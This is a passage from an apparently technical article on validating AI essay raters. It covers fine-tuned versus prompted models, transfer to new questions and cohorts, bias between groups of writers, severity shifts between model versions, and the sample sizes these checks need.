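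Hardy also found that decoder-only models, which write text and include the GPT family, had an average QWK 0.37 lower than models with an encoder, such as BERT. The analysis used transformed QWK values, so this figure is probably not in ordinary QWK points. On the transformed scale, a drop of 0.37 from a QWK of 0.70 would lead to about 0.46. The gap is hard to attribute to design alone, because an encoder needs training before it can score anything, while people often use a decoder with only a prompt.

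Fine-tuned models still have room to improve on these questions. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* reports 0.61 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 0.74 for fine-tuned BERT. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) reports 0.75 to 0.96 for human scorers, with an average of 0.88.

Outside that dataset, a strong prompted model has often matched a weaker fine-tuned one. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had a QWK of 0.86 on the citizenship questions, against 0.83 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. GPT-5 agreed with paper reviewers slightly more than OpenReviewer did. In the GCSE study by Fox and colleagues, prompted models agreed with the examiners more than the examiners agreed with each other. Most of the prompted results that Hardy cites come from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are now old. A developer who already has a small fine-tuned rater should therefore compare it again with a current prompted model that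 has good examples and a fitted correction.

A fine-tuned rater may also need correction. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* notes that such a model can inherit bias from its training data, and applies a linear correction to its scores. The method measures the model's errors towards the low and high ends of the scale on held-out essays, then shifts the two ends of the new scores accordingly, with no further training. But a correction that depends on the ends can be unstable, as Züfle and colleagues found when they matched the lowest and highest scores of prompted models. Fitting the mean and standard deviation on the held-out essays uses all of the scores. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, just adding a constant would have removed most of the severity.

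## Checking a fine-tuned rater on new tasks, groups and model versions

A fine-tuned rater can do well on held-out essays and still fail in use, because those essays usually share the training essays' questions, rubric, year and mix of students. Each check below changes one of these.

| Check | What it needs | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Human scores for questions or rubrics absent from training | The rater applies one task's share of each score to another | Lower agreement, or a wrong average on some tasks |
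| New cohort | Human scores for a random sample of this year's work | The rater pulls a changed population toward the old average | A gap between model and human averages that was absent last year |
| Groups | Enough human-scored work from each group | Opposite errors that cancel out, or bias learned from human raters | Different errors by group; learned bias shows only against an independent reference |
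| New version | A fixed set of essays, scored by both versions | A change in severity | A nonzero average difference on the same essays |

### New tasks

A fine-tuned rater learns how common each score is in its training data, which can make its predictions wrong on a new question. Suppose people gave full marks to 40% of the training answers but would give them to only 10% of answers to a harder question. If the rater gives one answer a 50% probability of full marks, the answer's text has raised the odds from 2:3 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5. On the harder question the starting odds are 1:9, so the same evidence supports odds of only 1:6, or 14%. A rater that still assumes the training share will give too many top scores on hard questions and too few on easy ones.

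To catch this, the developer has to hold out whole questions and, for each one, compare how often the model and the human raters give each score.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that fine-tuned raters could do poorly on tasks they were not trained for. It tested four small open models trained to judge chatbot responses. Prometheus, trained to score single responses, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. JudgeLM, trained to compare two responses, reached only 0.40 on that test. Asking two of the models to judge factual accuracy gave about the same results as the original general prompt, so the new instructions apparently had little effect. These models are now obsolete, but it is still worth changing the rubric in the prompt to see whether the scores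 change.

Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *ALICE*, keeping 22 of the 112 questions out of training. The dataset had 16,572 German-language answers to science and maths questions. People had scored how well each answer addressed the question, how well it used particular concepts, and whether it showed skills such as reasoning. The table gives F1 in percent for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, trained in three ways, and for prompted GPT-5-mini.

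| Rater | Overall, known questions | Overall, new | Concepts, known | Concepts, new | Skills, known | Skills, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels, no rubric | 76.2 | 66.4 | 54.7 | 41.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 |
| Fixed levels, with rubric | 75.1 | 65.1 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 59.5 |
| Answer matched to each level's description | 76.7 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | – | 66.1 | – | 59.9 | – | 59.5 |

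The fine-tuned versions lost between 7 and 19 points on new questions. The version that compared the answer with a description of every level lost the least on all three scores. Sun and colleagues suggest that this version depends less on how common each level was in training, which fits the example above. However, their main results don't include how often the models chose each level. The new questions may also be harder. Results for GPT-5-mini on the known questions would help show how much of the drop comes from that.

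Transfer can be much easier when the tasks are alike. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* trained a Gemma rater on 480 TOEFL essays on two questions, then used it to score 12,100 essays on eight others. QWK was between 0.68 and 0.73 on all eight, and the small differences in exact agreement could easily be due to chance. Every question required the same kind of argument and used the same rubric, whereas each ALICE question has its own rubric.

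Steady agreement can still hide differences in severity. On a TOEFL question about broad and specialized knowledge, the Gemma rater put 79% of the official high-band essays in the high band and 55% of the low-band essays in the low band. On a question about guided tours, the figures were 63% and 60%. Overall agreement was almost the same, 78% and 77%, but the rater seems to have been more severe on the tour essays. (The bands are broad, so those essays may also have been weaker within their bands.)

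A new rubric is also a new task, and a fair test of it needs new essays too. *When Rubrics Change* withheld some of its six critical-thinking rubrics from training. The fine-tuned model's F1 of 0.35, given earlier, is for rubrics and essays that were both new to it. F1 rose to 0.43 when the training data included the test essays with human scores under other rubrics. Newly written essays won't have such scores, so 0.35 is the more realistic figure. Zero-shot GPT-5 reached 0.45.

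### New cohorts

Suppose a school trains a rater on last year's essays, whose true scores average 3.0. The rater's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true scores, and training with squared error has pulled them toward 3.0. This year's students write better, and their true scores average 3.5. If the rater's underlying estimate of each essay is the true score plus unrelated noise, its average score rises by only 0.8², or 64%, of the real change, to 3.32.

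| Scores | Average last year | Average this year | At 4 or above last year | At 4 or above this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 3.00 | 3.50 | 16% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned rater | 3.00 | 3.32 | 11% | 20% |
| Same rater, stretched with last year's formula | 3.00 | 3.40 | 16% | 27% |
| Same rater, ranked and mapped anew to last year's distribution | 3.00 | 3.00 | 16% | 16% |

(The percentages assume bell-shaped distributions and fractional scores.)

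Stretching the scores to match the human spread recovers some of the hidden gain, and a quantile mapping fitted last year and left unchanged would do the same here. But if the school ranks this year's essays against each other and assigns them last year's score distribution, the whole gain disappears, as would a decline.

People therefore need to score a random sample of this year's essays. In this example, they would find that the fine-tuned rater now scores 0.18 points too low on average, although its average was exactly right last year. The school could then fit a new offset. Human standards may have changed too, so the sample should include some of last year's essays, mixed in without being marked as older. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) advises testing programs to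 decide in advance how to use responses with agreed scores to track raters' accuracy.

When a rater scores other models' outputs, each new model adds a new population of outputs. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard maths problems, using answers from older, weaker models. Every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the old ones only slightly. Nearly every judge was also less accurate on questions that weren't in its training data than on new answers to questions that were. These judges chose between answers rather than scoring them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rater's scores would become too severe or too lenient.

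### Groups of writers

A rater can match the overall human score distribution exactly and still score one group too high and another too low. Suppose groups A and B have 50 writers each, and people give half of each group a 3 and half a 4. The rater gives a 4 to 35 writers in group A and 15 in group B, and a 3 to everyone else. Its totals match the human totals of 50 3s and 50 4s, and it may agree with people on as many as 80 of the 100 essays. But if a 4 is a pass, the rater passes 70% of group A and 30% of group B, while people pass 50% of each. Casabianca and colleagues recommend comparing model and human averages, and QWK, within each group.

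The Gemma rater's results on TOEFL essays resemble this. Its agreement with the official bands was similar for German and Japanese speakers, at 77% and 79%, but it put 86% of German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, compared with 52% for Japanese speakers. Within the low, medium and high bands, writers with European first languages scored 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale than writers with East Asian first languages. The number of training essays doesn't explain the gap, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of training essays, but scores were too high for one group and too low for the other.

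Part of the gap probably reflects essay quality rather than bias. The European writers had higher official scores overall, so their essays in a given band were probably better on average. Error in the human scores adds to this difference through regression to the mean. If scores in each region are roughly bell-shaped and 80% of the variance in the human scores reflects real differences in quality, even a perfect rater would show gaps of about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.23 points in the low, medium and high bands. On those assumptions, bias accounts for about half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands and less in the high band. The public dataset gives only the bands, so settling the question would require the original scores or a new round of human scoring.

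Training can also pull groups' scores toward the overall average, by the same arithmetic that hid part of the cohort's gain. With that example's numbers, a group whose true scores average 0.5 points below everyone else's would be scored 0.18 points too high on average. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports this kind of upward shift for lower-scoring groups in a small fine-tuned model. Adding writers' demographic details to the input raised some groups' scores further. This pull can't explain the TOEFL offset, which lowered scores for East Asian writers, who were already the lower-scoring group.

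Other trained scorers show smaller or less consistent differences. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender, language or task in scorers of French certification essays. Small differences by language and task appeared only among essays on which human raters agreed weakly, and in only one of ten models trained on different parts of the data. But *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) found larger differences between groups than the researchers expected, and the researchers were especially concerned about students learning English. Because results can vary between training runs, a developer should repeat the group check after each one.

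These comparisons cannot reveal a bias that the model shares with the human raters. If people score group B half a point too low for equal work, and the text contains clues to the writer's group, a well-trained model will learn to do the same. Its average error against the human scores can then be zero in both groups. Removing names from essays is not enough to prevent this, because the writing itself contains such clues. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o correctly inferred the writer's first-language background in 75% to 87% of the cases where it gave a definite answer.

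Casabianca and colleagues recommend checking the fairness of the human ratings before using them for fine-tuning, for instance by comparing agreement between human raters across groups. This can show that raters scored one group carelessly, but it can miss a bias they share, because they will still agree. A more direct test is to edit features that the rubric says to ignore, such as spelling typical of one group, and see whether the human and model scores change.

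### New versions

Sunkavalli's audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 Portuguese essays. A positive shift means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change | Shift in average score (points of 1,000) | Change in QWK, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
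| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could produce, and they had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet family. Sunkavalli had predicted that QWK would stay the same while severity changed, but QWK changed in four of the five pairs. In the fifth, Llama, severity shifted by 71 points without a detectable change in QWK.

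To catch such shifts, Sunkavalli proposes scoring the same 20 essays with both versions and testing whether the average difference is zero. Comparing the versions essay by essay removes the effect of large differences in quality between essays. These per-essay differences in score had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. The test had at least an 86% chance of catching each of four of the five shifts. Detecting the fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, would take about 100 essays.

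Comparing model versions requires no human scores, but by itself it can't show which version is closer to the human scale. Monitoring QWK requires human scores, and with 20 essays it would catch the largest shift only 77% of the time. QWK also doesn't give the size or direction of the shift, which are both needed to correct it.

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two rounds of scoring, its students' scores would have appeared to fall by 133 points even with no real change. Fitting a separate offset for each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points for a single use. That standard deviation is less than half the error of a single offset fitted on 100 essays, probably because both offsets were fitted on the same essays, so most of the sampling error cancelled out.

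These were all prompted models on one hosting platform, so a shift could come from the platform's software or the model's weights. A developer who fine-tunes an open model and keeps the weights and software fixed avoids unannounced changes, but the scores can still shift after retraining, even if only to add more data, or after a switch to a newer base model. The Gemma design had a QWK of 0.83 when it was trained on 120 essays and scored 360 others. The version that scored the TOEFL collection was trained on all 480, which left no scored essays from the two training questions for checking it.

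The essay-by-essay comparison also works for retrained raters, because it needs only two sets of scores for the same essays. The shifts between versions may be smaller, because two versions fine-tuned on the same human scores should have more similar averages, although the audit didn't test this. Detecting smaller shifts would take more than 20 essays. The monitoring essays must also stay out of the training data.

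### How many essays a check needs

The checks on tasks, cohorts and groups all involve the average difference between model and human scores. As described earlier, Kucia and colleagues add five essays at a time until they can detect such a bias. They test each sample by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With five essays, for example, they draw five of the score differences at random, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this 10,000 times and check whether the range containing the middle 95% of the averages excludes zero.

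Five essays are too few for a reliable check. If all five differences have the same sign, every average of them does too, so the range of averages must exclude zero. An unbiased rater that is equally likely to score too high or too low will produce five differences of the same sign by chance one time in 16.

For larger samples, a simple formula gives similar results. If b is the bias and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the range typically starts to exclude zero at about

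n = 4 × (s / b)²

For example, Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of −0.39 points on ASAP 2.0 when its prompt contained no rubric. Kucia and colleagues' published figures imply an s of about 0.80, so the formula gives 17 essays, and the bootstrap needed 20. With the full rubric, the bias was −0.05 and s was about 0.86. The formula gives about 1,200 essays for these values, while the bootstrap needed 515 on one part of the dataset and 1,460 on the other.

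A sample of this size has only about an even chance of revealing the bias, but doubling the sample raises the chance to about 80%. When s is 0.8 points, the doubled sample is 20 essays for a bias of half a point, 80 for a quarter and 500 for a tenth. Detecting the 0.18-point shortfall in the cohort example would take about 90 essays, or more if the human scores contain error. Comparing two groups requires twice as many essays from each, so detecting a quarter-point difference between their biases takes about 160 per group. The TOEFL collection has only 15 low-band essays by German speakers, too few for such a comparison.

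A small sample can miss a real bias. It is safer to decide on the largest acceptable bias in advance and collect enough essays for the whole range of plausible biases to fall within that limit. A rater that is unbiased on average can still have other faults. On one part of DREsS, Kucia and colleagues found no bias in Llama's content scores with all 6,508 essays, but across the dataset those scores were less spread out than the human scores and agreed with them only moderately.
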